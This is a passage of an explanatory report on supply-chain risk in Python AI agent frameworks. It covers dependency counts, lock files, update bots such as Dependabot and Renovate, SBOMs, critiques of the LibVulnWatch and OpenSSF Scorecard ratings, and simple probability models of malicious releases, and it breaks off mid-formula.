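# Dependency risk in AI agent frameworks: how dependency counts, automatic updates and software bills of materials affect exposure to supply-chain attacks

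## How agent frameworks use outside packages and how exposure arises

An agent framework is a software library for building programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. A tool may search the web, query a database, run code or send an email. LangChain, CrewAI and Microsoft Agent Framework are well-known frameworks, and in *ADK Arena*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found 51 popular ones for Python alone. Most frameworks are built around a loop. The program sends the model a task and descriptions of the available tools, the model replies with a request to use one, and the framework runs that tool and returns the result. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

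Much of the code an agent framework uses comes from outside packages. A package is a bundle of code that its maintainers publish, under a name and version number, in a public registry such as the Python Package Index (PyPI) or npm, its JavaScript counterpart. A framework usually reaches a model through a client package from the model's provider, fetches web pages with a general-purpose web package, and looks up documents through packages that connect to databases. These packages are part of the program's software supply chain, and a supply-chain attack reaches the program through one of them.

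Many agent frameworks depend on the same few packages. Of the 51 frameworks that Huang and colleagues examined, 38 require pydantic, which checks that data has the expected structure; 24 require openai, the client for OpenAI's models; 23 require requests, which fetches web pages; and 22 require pyyaml, which reads configuration files. Fourteen use LangChain. A bad release of pydantic could therefore affect about three quarters of these frameworks at once.

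### One install, step by step

Courier, an invented agent framework, comes with a requirements list, also called a manifest. Each entry names an outside package and gives a version constraint, the rule saying which versions of that package an installer may use. *Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates* (Singla, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) defines a dependency as this pair. The packages that a project names in its own list are its direct dependencies. Courier has three: modelclient, version 2.0 or later; webfetch, version 1.4 or later but below 2.0; and vectorstore, version 3.1 exactly.

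The vectorstore entry is pinned, meaning it allows only one version. The other two float: they allow a range of versions, so a fresh install can pick up a new release. Real frameworks mix the two approaches. Of the 1,223 dependency entries that Huang and colleagues collected, 35.0% pinned an exact version and 25.5% set no version bound.

Now a developer installs Courier. The installer contains a resolver, the component that turns a list of requirements into a list of exact versions. According to pip's *Dependency Resolution*, pip, the standard Python installer, starts from the most recent version of a package, reads that package's own requirements, and repeats the process for each of those. If two choices turn out to clash, it goes back and tries an older version. The company Astral makes a newer installer, uv, which by default also prefers the latest version, as Astral's *Resolution* explains.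 For Courier the outcome might look like this:

| Package | Who requires it, and in what version | Newest release | Version installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| modelclient | Courier: 2.0 or later | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| webfetch | Courier: 1.4 or later, below 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| vectorstore | Courier: exactly 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| netcore | modelclient: any; webfetch: below 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| schema | modelclient: any; vectorstore: 2.1 or later | 2.8 | 2.8 |
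| htmlparse | webfetch: any | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| mathlib | vectorstore: 4.0 or later | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The three listed packages have become seven. The last four are transitive dependencies, which are installed only because another dependency requires them. The resolver may well have tried netcore 1.6 first to satisfy modelclient, then fallen back to 1.4 when it reached webfetch's limit. Courier's pin fixes only the version of vectorstore itself, so the versions of the packages it depends on, schema and mathlib, can still change.

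A dependency is direct only in relation to a particular project's dependency list. Courier has three direct dependencies, but if a developer's project names only Courier, that project has one direct dependency and seven transitive ones.

Astral gives the example of a one-line requirements file that asks for the web package Flask, version 2.0.0 or later, and resolves to seven packages. With the oldest permitted versions it resolves to six, because Flask 2.0.0 did not need the package blinker, so the number of packages depends on which versions are chosen. Mens and Decan (2024), in *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software*, report a comparison of seven package registries between 2012 and 2016, in which most packages with dependencies had few direct and many transitive ones, and more than half of the packages at the top of a dependency tree had at least three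 levels beneath them. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, studied 48 open-source projects across AI software in general, from data collection to model serving, and found 4,664 declared direct dependencies that resolved to 11,508 transitive packages.

Requirements lists can also omit packages that the code uses. Of the 54 links Huang and colleagues found between one agent framework and another, 40 appeared in the source code but in no requirements list, so a count of declared dependencies misses them. A user who runs code that relies on one of these links gets an error and has to install the missing package by hand.

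Once the resolver has finished, the installer can write a lock file, which records the exact version of every direct and transitive dependency for reuse in later installs. Python's standard format, defined in the Python Packaging User Guide's *pylock.toml Specification*, also includes a hash for each downloaded file, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. The installer checks each file against its hash, so an attacker cannot change the file without detection while keeping the same version number. According to Astral's *Locking and syncing*, a new release of a dependency does not make a uv lock file out of date. The locked version changes only if someone requests an upgrade or changes a constraint so that the old version no longer fits.

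This protection covers only a project's own builds. Courier's maintainers may keep a lock file so that their tests always run against the same versions, but that file has no effect on other projects that depend on Courier, according to *Libraries* from Poetry, another Python packaging tool. The same rule applies in JavaScript. Yarn's *Lockfiles for all* (2016) explains that the installer uses only the top project's lock file and ignores any inside the dependencies. So even if the maintainers tested Courier with schema 2.5, a developer who installs it today still gets 2.8. To keep the versions fixed, the developer needs their own lock file.

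Unlike lock files, constraints are published with the library, so Courier's maintainers could pin every dependency there. But exact pins can conflict. If one package requires exactly version 2.3.1 of a third package and another requires 2.4.2 or later, pip cannot install the two together. A pin in a published library also keeps fixes from users until the maintainers loosen it. A lock file in a framework's code repository is therefore evidence of which versions the maintainers build with, but it reveals little about which versions users install.

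### Two kinds of exposure

Suppose schema 2.9 comes out a month later. The developer can't tell from the version number whether they should want it.

A new release may fix a known vulnerability, which is an accidental, publicly disclosed security flaw in a package version. Attackers learn of the flaw from the disclosure, as users do. If version 2.8 of the schema package has such a flaw and 2.9 fixes it, everyone who stays on 2.8 remains open to attack. One such flaw, in the Java logging package Log4j, became public in December 2021 and caused widespread damage. Mens and Decan count outdated dependencies among the major sources of security vulnerabilities.

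A new version may also be a malicious release, which is one that someone publishes with deliberately harmful code, often through a stolen account or token. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a September 2025 attack in which an attacker phished a single npm maintainer and published altered versions of chalk, debug and around a dozen other very popular packages. The altered versions contained code that rewrote cryptocurrency wallet addresses. The victims were people who updated promptly, while those still on the old versions were safe. Attackers can also deliver malicious packages in other ways, such as typosquatting, where they give a package a name close to a popular one and wait for somebody to mistype. The timing of updates matters much less for those attacks.

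Both dangers have an exposure window, the time during which a vulnerable or malicious version can be installed or is in use. For a known vulnerability, the window lasts until the user upgrades, and a user who upgrades before any attack has usually suffered no harm. For a malicious release, the window opens at publication. Removing the release from the registry prevents new installs but doesn't help a machine that has already run the code, and any stolen keys remain usable until their owner replaces them. Upgrading promptly to schema 2.9 therefore shortens exposure to the known vulnerability but may expose the developer to a malicious release, so a single figure for "exposure" can mislead.

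### Three practices that go by the name of automatic updates

The phrase "automatic updates" covers practices that differ in who looks at a new version before it runs.

The most cautious way to automate updates is to have a bot propose each one and a person decide whether to accept it. An update bot is a service that proposes or applies newer versions of dependencies. GitHub's Dependabot, a common one, opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change that maintainers can read, test and accept or refuse. GitHub's *Dependabot pull requests* describes its security updates, which follow an alert that the project depends on a vulnerable version and include release notes and commit details for the reviewer. Dependabot's version updates follow new releases. Since July 2026, version updates have by default waited at least three days after a new version is published, a delay often called a cooldown,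 while security updates still open at once, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). The delay reduces exposure to newly published malicious versions, and exempting security updates avoids prolonging exposure to known vulnerabilities.

Even a proposed update carries some risk, because a pull request commonly starts the project's tests, which install that version. Malicious code may then run on the build server before anyone has read it.

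Renovate, another update bot, can merge its own pull requests without human review once the tests pass. In one mode it skips the pull request and writes the change straight to the main code, so the only trace of a successful update is a new entry in the project's history. Such tests are good at catching a new version that breaks something, but they can easily miss one that works normally while copying passwords. Renovate's maintainers suggest that the lowest-risk update to merge this way is probably a complete refresh of the lock file, which leaves the requirements list unchanged and installs the newest versions it allows. That is a reasonable judgment about the risk of broken builds, but it is doubtful as protection against malicious releases, because the refresh takes in the newest permitted version of every package in the tree, including transitive ones, in a single step.

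A floating constraint can bring in a new version without an update bot. Whenever someone installs Courier afresh without a lock file, on a new laptop or a test server, the resolver picks the newest version the constraint allows that day, without anyone proposing or approving the change. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package for calling many providers' models through one interface. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warned projects that had pulled it in as an unpinned transitive dependency, for instance through an agent framework. Users of the official ready-made image were not affected, because its requirements were pinned.

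Dependabot in Courier's own repository changes the maintainers' requirements list and lock file. Those changes affect users only when the maintainers publish a new Courier release with new constraints. Meanwhile, fresh installs continue to pull in new package versions wherever a constraint is floating, whether or not the maintainers use Dependabot.

### What a bill of materials records

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, ideally with their versions and their relationships to one another. Mens and Decan also include licenses, vendors and security vulnerabilities, and name CycloneDX and SPDX as the most common formats. A US executive order and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act require or recommend SBOMs. The SBOM for the developer's copy of Courier would list Courier itself and the seven components in the table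 above.

An SBOM resembles a lock file, and Astral's uv can export a lock file as a CycloneDX SBOM. An installer uses a lock file to decide what to install, whereas people use an SBOM to look up later what a program contains. When news comes that schema 2.9 is malicious, a company with several hundred programs can search its SBOMs for that name and version instead of inspecting every machine. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the security of agent systems, recommends SBOMs for tracing where components came from and responding quickly to incidents. An SBOM does not by itself block an install or fix a flaw. An SBOM that Courier's maintainers generate on their own machines also may not match what a user's resolver picks, for the same reason that their lock file may not.

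*AgentFlow* (2026) points out that existing SBOMs list packages, build products and vulnerability data, while an agent can also find, install and call third-party components as it runs. An SBOM written when the program is built cannot list components that the agent adds later. These components include skills, which are bundles of instructions and code that an agent loads for a task, and MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to a model through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol.

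### Why agent frameworks are worth attacking

Python does not isolate packages from one another, so even a minor transitive package runs with the same permissions as the model client. Once a program loads htmlparse, for example, the code in htmlparse can read the same files as the rest of the program, open network connections, and read environment variables, the settings where developers often keep secret keys.

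The data and access within that reach are unusually valuable in an agent program. They nearly always include a key for a model provider, which a thief can use at the owner's expense. They may also include cloud credentials, database passwords, and access to any mail or code-hosting accounts the agent's tools connect to. According to LiteLLM, the malicious versions of its package searched for environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords, the SSH keys that open remote machines, and the tokens that control Kubernetes server clusters.

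Ordinary web servers also hold secrets, so agents differ from them in degree. But an agent needs its access to be useful, so a developer cannot simply remove that access. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* adds that an upstream compromise can affect the agent's behavior, and that attackers can carry data out through legitimate tool channels. A stolen file sent through the agent's own email tool looks much like normal use of that tool.

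Rating schemes for agent frameworks give credit for few direct dependencies, for automatic updates and for an SBOM. The credit rests on three claims, which the evidence may or may not bear out:

1. Fewer direct dependencies mean less exposure. Every package is one more place for a flaw and one more account for an attacker to steal, but the resolver installs the transitive packages as well, so the claim holds only if the short list at the top tells us something about the whole tree.
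2. Automatic updates mean less exposure. This requires that the time saved in fixing known vulnerabilities outweigh the added risk of taking a malicious release early, and the balance may differ between a reviewed proposal, an unreviewed merge and a floating constraint.
3. An SBOM means less exposure. For that, the list has to match what is actually running, and somebody has to act on it in time.

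## Ratings and package counts of agent frameworks

LibVulnWatch, a system for rating open-source AI libraries, combines all three claims in a single rule. Wu, Cho and colleagues (2025) used it to grade 20 libraries. Its language-model agents search the web and write a risk report on each library. Nine of the 20 are agent frameworks: Browser Use, CrewAI, MetaGPT, LangGraph, SmolAgents, Stagehand, Composio, Pydantic AI and Google's Agent Development Kit. The rest are machine-learning libraries, such as PyTorch, and tools, such as LangChain, for running or connecting language models.

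### How LibVulnWatch scores dependencies

Starting from a library's name, a planning agent outlines a report on five subjects: licensing, security, maintenance, dependencies and regulation. For each subject, other agents write search queries, read the Google results and draft findings. A reviewing agent approves the draft or triggers more searches, up to a fixed limit. A last agent merges the five drafts and adds a summary. Every agent runs on gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and a full report costs about ten cents.

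Each subject gets a score from 1 (high risk) to 5 (low risk). For dependencies, the agents work from these criteria:

| Score | SBOM | Direct dependencies | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, low risk | Available | Fewer than 20 | Evidence of automatic updates |
| 3, medium risk | Partial | 20 to 50 | Some visibility of transitive dependencies |
| 1, high risk | None | More than 50 | Known vulnerable transitive dependencies |

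An agent may give a 2 or a 4 to a case that falls in between. The scale is harsher than it looks because agents must treat missing information on any key factor as high risk and look for the most worrying factor in each subject, even when the others seem fine. In effect, a 5 requires everything in the top row, while a single item from the bottom row can produce a 1. Courier, with its three direct dependencies, would get a 1 if its maintainers published no SBOM, however promptly they applied updates. That seems severe, since a developer can largely fix the problem by exporting an SBOM from their own lock file.

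Wu and colleagues give almost no basis for the numbers 20 and 50. They describe their categories as adapted from established risk taxonomies, but the cut-offs come from the prompts they wrote for the agents, which don't explain them. The paper doesn't link 20 or 50 direct dependencies to a change in vulnerabilities or attacks, or test the finished scores against harm. Its evaluation measures how many of another tool's checks the reports touch on and how many extra issues they raise.

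The dependency counts may also be unreliable. The agents cannot query GitHub's data directly, so their prompts suggest searching the web for a project's requirements.txt or package.json file. Many Python projects now list their requirements in pyproject.toml instead. The number of dependencies an agent finds therefore depends partly on the search results.

### One score for every library

All 20 libraries scored 1 on dependencies, so the score does not distinguish one framework from another. Its correlation with any other measure is undefined, because the formula divides by the score's standard deviation, which is zero here. The score also doesn't affect the overall ranking, because it adds the same amount to every library's total.

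The uniform result may be partly real. Wu and colleagues report that missing SBOMs were widespread, and under their rule a missing SBOM is enough for a 1. But the prompts also favor low ratings. They require at least one high-risk item in every section of a report, and if no clear high risk turns up, the agent must pick the most concerning factor and explain why it is a high risk. The summary template also includes a sample row for each subject, and the one for dependencies shows the worst rating, one star. The model evidently did not just copy the template, since 17 of the 20 libraries got a 1 for security, where the sample shows three stars. Still, because the agent had to report a high risk in every section, its reports are weak evidence that high risk is common.

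The paper's results for JAX, a Google library for numerical computing, give a sense of how reliable the individual findings are. Wu and colleagues print a model-written comparison between the LibVulnWatch report on JAX and the results of OpenSSF Scorecard, an automated checker. Scorecard found that JAX uses Dependabot. The LibVulnWatch report described a critical lack of dependency management and did not mention Dependabot, although automatic updates are one of the three things its rule requires. Scorecard also found 18 existing vulnerabilities, whereas the report found no recent ones. The two may have looked in different places, since Scorecard also counts flaws in a project's dependencies. According to the comparison, LibVulnWatch found twelve issues that Scorecard missed, but one of them is a restrictive license for laboratory mice that a research institute sells under the name JAX, not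 for the software.

The overall trust score has a smaller fault. Wu and colleagues define it as the average of the five subject scores:

Trust score = (licensing + security + maintenance + dependencies + regulation) / 5

Their table, however, lists the sum of the scores. JAX, which scored 5, 3, 4, 1 and 1, is listed as 14, but the formula gives 2.8. The libraries rank in the same order either way. The version that Wu and colleagues published in the proceedings of a July 2025 workshop at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, has the same cut-offs, dependency scores and mismatch.

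By July 2025, LibVulnWatch's *Vulnerability Assessment Leaderboard* had grown to 27 libraries and showed true averages. On dependencies, 25 libraries scored 1, while Pydantic AI and Browser Use scored 2. According to the leaderboard's introduction, lower scores mean lower risk, which is the reverse of the paper's scale. The paper must be right, because most permissive licenses score 4 or 5 on the leaderboard as well. A reader who relied on the introduction would conclude that LangGraph, which has the lowest average, is the least risky library.

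The table compares the two sets of results for the nine agent frameworks and LangChain, with the paper's sums converted to averages.

| Framework | Dependency score, paper | Dependency score, leaderboard | Trust score, paper | Trust score, leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Agent Development Kit | 1 | 1 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| MetaGPT | 1 | 1 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Pydantic AI | 1 | 2 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
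| CrewAI | 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| LangChain | 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Composio | 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Stagehand | 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| SmolAgents | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| LangGraph | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The paper's data date from May 2025, so at most a couple of months separate the two columns. Pydantic AI rose from the middle of the group to share first place, and MetaGPT fell from third to near the bottom. Composio's total barely moved because its license score rose from 1 to 4 while its maintenance score fell from 5 to 2. Projects seldom go from the worst license grade to nearly the best in a few weeks, so much of the change in scores probably comes from the model and its search results.

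### What OpenSSF Scorecard checks

Scorecard is a more mechanical rating. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, and it runs a fixed set of tests on a project's GitHub repository. Scorecard's *Build better security habits* puts the number of checks at 18. Each one yields a score from 0 to 10, and the overall score is a weighted average:

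Overall score = Σ (weight × check score) / Σ weight

Each check's weight depends on how serious a risk it addresses. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) lists the weights as 10 for a critical risk, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low. If a check finds no conclusive evidence, Scorecard records −1 and leaves the check out of the average. Scorecard therefore doesn't penalize a project for missing information, whereas LibVulnWatch would give missing information the lowest score.

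Scorecard checks whether a project uses Dependabot or Renovate to update its dependencies, and gives this check a high-risk weight. A project that uses another update tool scores badly on it. According to the Scorecard documentation, the check only shows whether the bot is enabled, not whether it runs or whether anyone merges its pull requests. A project can therefore pass even if its maintainers ignore the proposed updates.

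The pinning check carries a medium weight, and its name is misleading. Zahan and colleagues explain that it searches Dockerfiles, shell scripts and GitHub workflows, which control how a project is built and tested. It does not read package.json, package-lock.json or setup.py, where JavaScript and Python developers set the versions of the packages their code uses. Courier could therefore get full marks on this check even if its requirements list did not pin any package to an exact version.

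Another high-weight check covers known vulnerabilities. Scorecard looks up the project and its dependencies in OSV, a public database that gathers security advisories from many sources. A project with no open vulnerabilities scores 10 and loses a point for each one found, down to a minimum of 0.

Suppose Courier's repository gave conclusive results on these three checks only. It scores 10 for having Dependabot enabled, 0 for an unpinned build and 6 for four open vulnerabilities. The overall score is (7.5 × 10 + 5 × 0 + 7.5 × 6) / 20, or 6.0. Without Dependabot it would be 2.25. The maintainers can gain those 3.75 points by adding one configuration file, even if they never accept an update. On a real repository, the effect would be smaller because other checks would also count towards the score.

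Scorecard's recent code also includes an SBOM check, which appears in the list of source files on pkg.go.dev, a documentation site for software written in Go. Scorecard therefore covers two of the three things LibVulnWatch rewards. It has no check for the third, the number of dependencies, which is the most obvious figure for agent frameworks to compete on.

### Do higher scores go with fewer vulnerabilities?

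Zahan and colleagues started with Scorecard results for 767,389 npm packages and 191,158 PyPI packages, and searched two vulnerability databases for each package name. After removing duplicates and poorly documented entries, they had 2,422 packages with 5,916 reported vulnerabilities. They then trained four statistical models to predict a package's number of vulnerabilities from its scores on the individual checks.

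The best model explained only 12% of the variation between packages, and the worst did slightly worse than guessing the average every time. A fifth model, which used only the overall score, explained 4%. In that model, each extra point went with about half a vulnerability more, although a higher score should go with fewer vulnerabilities.

Zahan and colleagues suspect that popularity explains the link between good practices and more reported flaws, so the link shouldn't be read as evidence that good practices cause flaws. The packages in their data averaged 72 million downloads, and widely used code attracts more people who look for bugs and report them. The sample also includes only packages with at least one reported vulnerability, so it leaves out any that good practice kept free of reported flaws. The researchers counted flaws in a package's own code, over its whole history, so the results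 are weak evidence about the flaws that a project inherits from its dependencies.

The study gives weak evidence on the two checks closest to the claims about dependencies. The update-tool check was statistically associated with vulnerability counts in an initial screening, but it was not among the important predictors in any of the four models. The pinning check was an important predictor in all four, but Zahan and colleagues withdrew pinning from their recommended practices because of the files the check does not cover.

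Zahan and Williams (2025) tried to fix these weaknesses in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* and got the opposite result. Higher overall scores went with fewer open vulnerabilities. They counted the vulnerabilities that were open at the time in 146,951 npm repositories and their dependencies, and adjusted for each project's age, size, contributors, downloads and number of direct dependencies. Repositories that scored above the median had about 1.9 fewer open vulnerabilities than similar repositories that scored below it. The average repository had 16.4 and the median repository had one, so a small number of very exposed projects strongly affect figures like these.

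Zahan and Williams describe the overall score as a weighted average of all 18 checks, one of which counts open vulnerabilities. If the score they analyzed included that check, its association with vulnerabilities is partly circular. Higher scores were associated with faster replacement of vulnerable dependencies in their regression, but with replacement about 75 days slower in their paired comparison. Each of the five practices they examined individually, including pinning, was associated with slower replacement.

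The study also provides no evidence for or against the claims about updates and dependency counts. Zahan and Williams had to omit the update-tool check because Scorecard's public dataset excludes it, as running it on so many repositories takes too much computing. They used the number of direct dependencies only as a control variable.

Sonatype, a company that sells supply-chain security tools, gives a more favorable verdict. Its *open source security practices* reports that an earlier analysis by the firm found Scorecard's checks highly predictive of whether a project is vulnerable. Zahan and colleagues describe that analysis as a set of models built on 12,786 Java projects. The models sorted projects into those with and without known vulnerabilities. This is easier than predicting how many vulnerabilities a project has, and it does not require leaving out projects with no known vulnerabilities,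 so the two findings can both be true.

The most recent test is *AgOSS*, in which Dudhaiya, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) assembled 66 farming software repositories, from sensor firmware to farm-management platforms, and used SBOMs to look up vulnerabilities in their dependencies. Scorecard results rose with community activity, but the researchers detected no association between those results and the number of vulnerabilities, their density, or the number that attackers are known to have exploited. The vulnerability figures varied with the kind of software. Sixty-six repositories are too few to rule out a modest effect, but the lack of association is plausible because many of Scorecard's checks concern how carefully a project handles its own code, and careful maintainers can still build on vulnerable packages.

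All of these studies use known vulnerabilities as the outcome, so none shows whether a good score protects users from malicious releases. A repository's update bot and security policy offer users little protection if an attacker steals the token used to publish its packages.

### Counting lines and counting packages

Dependency counts vary greatly with what one counts, even though they seem more solid than ratings. The 1,223 dependency entries that Huang and colleagues collected average about 24 for each of the 51 agent frameworks they studied, just inside LibVulnWatch's medium band. The 48 AI projects that Cesarano and Monperrus studied declared an average of about 97 direct dependencies, almost twice the threshold for high risk. These averages don't show how much projects differ, and either figure could change considerably depending on how a study treats optional dependencies.

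A set of LangChain figures from 2024 shows how a count can mislead in another way. In Microsoft's *Earning Agentic (and LangChain) Complexity* (2024), a group of the company's engineers argued that developers often adopt LangChain before they know whether they need it. They imagined a typical chatbot that answers questions about a company's documents, installed the four LangChain packages it would need, and reported the "total dependencies" of each:

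| Package | Version | Reported total |
|---|---|---|
| langchain-core | 0.2.28 | 24 |
| langchain-openai | 0.1.20 | 59 |
| langchain | 0.2.12 | 90 |
| langchain-community | 0.2.11 | 155 |

The engineers got these numbers by running pipdeptree, a program that prints a package's dependencies as an indented tree, and counting the lines. For Courier the tree would look like this:

```
courier
  modelclient
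    netcore
    schema
  webfetch
    netcore
    htmlparse
  vectorstore
    schema
    mathlib
```

That makes ten lines for seven dependencies, because the first line is Courier itself, and netcore and schema each appear twice, once for each package that requires them. In a larger tree the repetition can grow quickly, since a popular package may appear under dozens of parents, with its own dependencies listed again each time. So 155 is an upper limit on the number of packages langchain-community depends on, and the true figure may be far lower. Adding the four totals together would cause more double counting, because langchain and langchain-openai both include langchain-core.

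Microsoft's engineers also ran pip-audit, which checks installed versions against databases of known vulnerabilities, and it found none. A project with many dependencies can therefore pass an audit, but this does not prove that a large dependency tree is safe. The audit covered one set of packages on one day, and pip-audit cannot recognize a malicious release that nobody has reported yet. The post advises keeping dependencies to a minimum because, as a general matter, each one adds risk. Its own measurements neither support nor refute that argument.

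In the same post, the engineers suggest that developers who want only bug fixes use a requirements file that allows any version of langchain from 0.2.0 up to, but not including, 0.3.0. They point out, though, that LangChain also put new features into those small releases. The range would also allow a malicious 0.2 release on the next fresh install.

These figures describe LangChain as it was more than two years ago, so they are not a reliable measure of its size today.

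### One direct dependency

Microsoft's own Agent Framework is a more recent and stranger example. In July 2026, *agent-framework*, a page in depscope's online package directory, listed one direct dependency for version 1.11.0 on PyPI. Under LibVulnWatch's cut-offs, that count gets the best possible rating.

The single entry is `agent-framework-core[all]`. The word in brackets names an extra, a group of dependencies that the installer adds only on request. Maintainers use extras for features that many users can do without, such as support for a particular database. Here, "all" selects every optional integration, so the agent-framework package mainly installs other packages.

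The core's dependency count also depends on whether optional dependencies are included. PyPI Stats' *agent-framework-core* lists four required dependencies (pydantic, typing-extensions, python-dotenv and opentelemetry-api) for version 1.0.1, from April 2026, and marks the rest as optional. For version 1.2.1, from the same month, depscope's *agent-framework-core* gives a total of 28, most of them optional integrations with services such as Anthropic's models, Amazon's Bedrock and Azure's search and database products.

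| What the figure counts | Version and date | Direct dependencies | LibVulnWatch band by count alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent-framework | 1.11.0, July 2026 | 1 | Low risk |
| agent-framework-core, required only | 1.0.1, April 2026 | 4 | Low risk |
| agent-framework-core, required and optional | 1.2.1, April 2026 | 28 | Medium risk |

The agent-framework package has the fewest direct dependencies but brings in the most code. Its single listed requirement installs agent-framework-core, its integrations and the integrations' own dependencies. Installing agent-framework-core alone brings in only four direct dependencies and whatever those require.

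Any project could lower its direct count this way. If Courier's maintainers renamed their package courier-core and published a nearly empty package under the old name, Courier's direct count would fall from three to one, while a fresh install would grow from eight packages to nine. Every flaw and every account that an attacker might steal would still be there. A rating that rewards a low direct count gives maintainers a reason to make this change, though Microsoft's reason for its own arrangement is to let beginners install everything with one command.

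The larger figure of 28 can overstate exposure. Most of those entries are packages that Microsoft publishes from the same repository as the core, so they add few new organizations that a user has to trust. Outside publishers appear one level further down, where an integration needs a client package from the company whose service it connects to. Exposure to stolen accounts depends on the number of separate publishers in the whole dependency tree, which neither a count of direct dependencies nor a count of packages measures.

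The contents of the thin package also change. In its installation guide for version 1.0.0, Microsoft said that the standard command installs the core and every integration package, and recommended selective installation for anyone who wanted fewer dependencies. By November, according to Microsoft's *agent-framework 1.26.0* (2026), the same command installed the core and the "standard" integrations, with experimental modules available separately, so a package count made in spring may be out of date by winter.

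The release number of agent-framework also does not determine which versions of its component packages a user gets. According to the April release notes, Microsoft set the version constraints between several of these packages to 1.0.0 or later but below 2 (Microsoft, 2026). Under these constraints, a fresh install without a lock file can pick up any newer 1.x version of the packages they cover.

Depscope gives agent-framework a health score of 79 out of 100 and the label "safe to use". The score adds up points for maintenance, popularity, security, maturity and community. Agent-framework gets full marks for security, with a note that it has no known vulnerabilities. The number of dependencies is not a scored category, so this rating also doesn't measure how many other packages a user has to trust.

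A fair comparison between frameworks would use the same task for each, such as a chatbot that calls one provider's model and searches one database. For each framework, someone would install only what the task needs into an empty environment, record the date and the extras, and count the distinct packages and their publishers. The count would still measure size rather than harm. But a framework would not get a lower count just because its main package is thin, and each package would be counted once, whereas a printed dependency tree can list the same package several times.

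## Models of dependency count and update timing

Estimating risk from a package count also requires knowing how often attackers publish a malicious version of a package, and how likely a user is to install that version before the registry removes it. Attack rates are uncertain, so the formulas below are better for showing which quantities matter than for forecasting risk.

### From a package count to a yearly risk

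Let pᵢ be the chance that attackers publish a malicious release of package i in a given year. The package then gets through the year clean with chance 1 − pᵢ. If attacks on different packages are independent, the chance that all n packages stay clean is the product of these terms, and so:

Chance of at least one malicious release = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose every p is 0.1%, or one malicious release per package in a thousand years. That figure is an assumption, picked for easy arithmetic.

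| Packages in the tree | Calculation | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 − 0.999¹⁵ | 1.5% |
| 60 | 1 − 0.999⁶⁰ | 5.8% |
| 155 | 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁵ | 14.4% |

The figure of 155 packages is the upper limit for langchain-community in Microsoft's 2024 count. When each package's risk is small, the combined yearly risk is close to the sum of the individual probabilities, p. In a tree of this size, adding or removing ten packages therefore changes that risk by a little under one percentage point.

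The formula treats direct and transitive dependencies alike, which is realistic for Python, where htmlparse runs with the same permissions as modelclient. Courier's three direct dependencies alone give a yearly chance of 0.3%, and all seven dependencies give 0.7%. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) sampled 10,000 popular GitHub projects that use npm and found that the median project had 11 direct and 150 transitive dependencies in production. Counting only the 11 gives a yearly chance of 1.1%, whereas counting all 161 gives 14.9%. Counting only direct dependencies would give Microsoft's agent-framework, which has one, a yearly chance of 0.1%, however many packages that dependency installs.

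Removing a direct dependency likewise helps only to the extent that it shrinks the whole tree. If Courier's maintainers dropped webfetch, htmlparse would be removed too, but netcore would stay because modelclient also requires it.

The formula suits malicious releases better than known vulnerabilities. Known vulnerabilities are so much more common that a large dependency tree is almost certain to contain at least one during a year, so developers learn very little from the probability of having one. They learn more from how many there are and how long each stays unfixed.

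### One risky package, or one busy maintainer

The least believable assumption in the example is that every package carries the same risk. If one package in the tree of 15 had a 5% yearly risk, perhaps because a single tired volunteer maintains it and reuses passwords, the total would rise from 1.5% to 6.3%, more than for 60 ordinary packages. Replacing that package would reduce the risk more than removing the other 14. An older model of PyPI, *An Ecological Approach to Software Supply Chain Risk Management*, allows for such differences by separating a package's own vulnerability from its exposure through other packages. It assigned the highest risk to projects around Zope and Plone, two long-lived web systems, because they were widely used and their core libraries no longer had maintainers.

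Independence also fails when packages share a maintainer, since an attacker who steals one account can publish bad versions of every package it controls. Suppose 20 accounts publish three packages each, and each account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one malicious release among the 60 packages is 2.0%, compared with 5.8% if each package had its own account. Attacks are rarer when accounts are shared, but each one exposes three packages, so the expected number of compromised packages per year is 0.06 in both cases.

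Maintainer accounts can outnumber packages because several people often hold publishing rights to the same package. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) examined 39 Python libraries, which brought in 88 distinct transitive packages maintained by 128 PyPI accounts. Pydantic, which most agent frameworks require, came with five dependencies and 14 maintainers. *I Know What You Imported Last Summer* (2021) reported that in 2019 the 10,000 most popular PyPI packages relied on code from an average of 49 maintainers. For the 39 libraries in the 2026 study, a 0.1% yearly risk per package gives an 8.4% chance of at least one compromise, while the same risk per account gives 12.0%. Accounts are the better unit for modelling account theft, but the 0.1% figure is a guess in both cases.

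### The chance of catching a bad release

So far the formula gives the chance that a malicious release appears somewhere in the tree. It harms a user only if they install it. For a user who makes one fresh install every T hours, with no lock file and a constraint that lets the new version in, and whose install times have nothing to do with the attacker's, the chance of catching a release that stays up for w hours is:

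Chance of catching it = w / T, up to a maximum of 1

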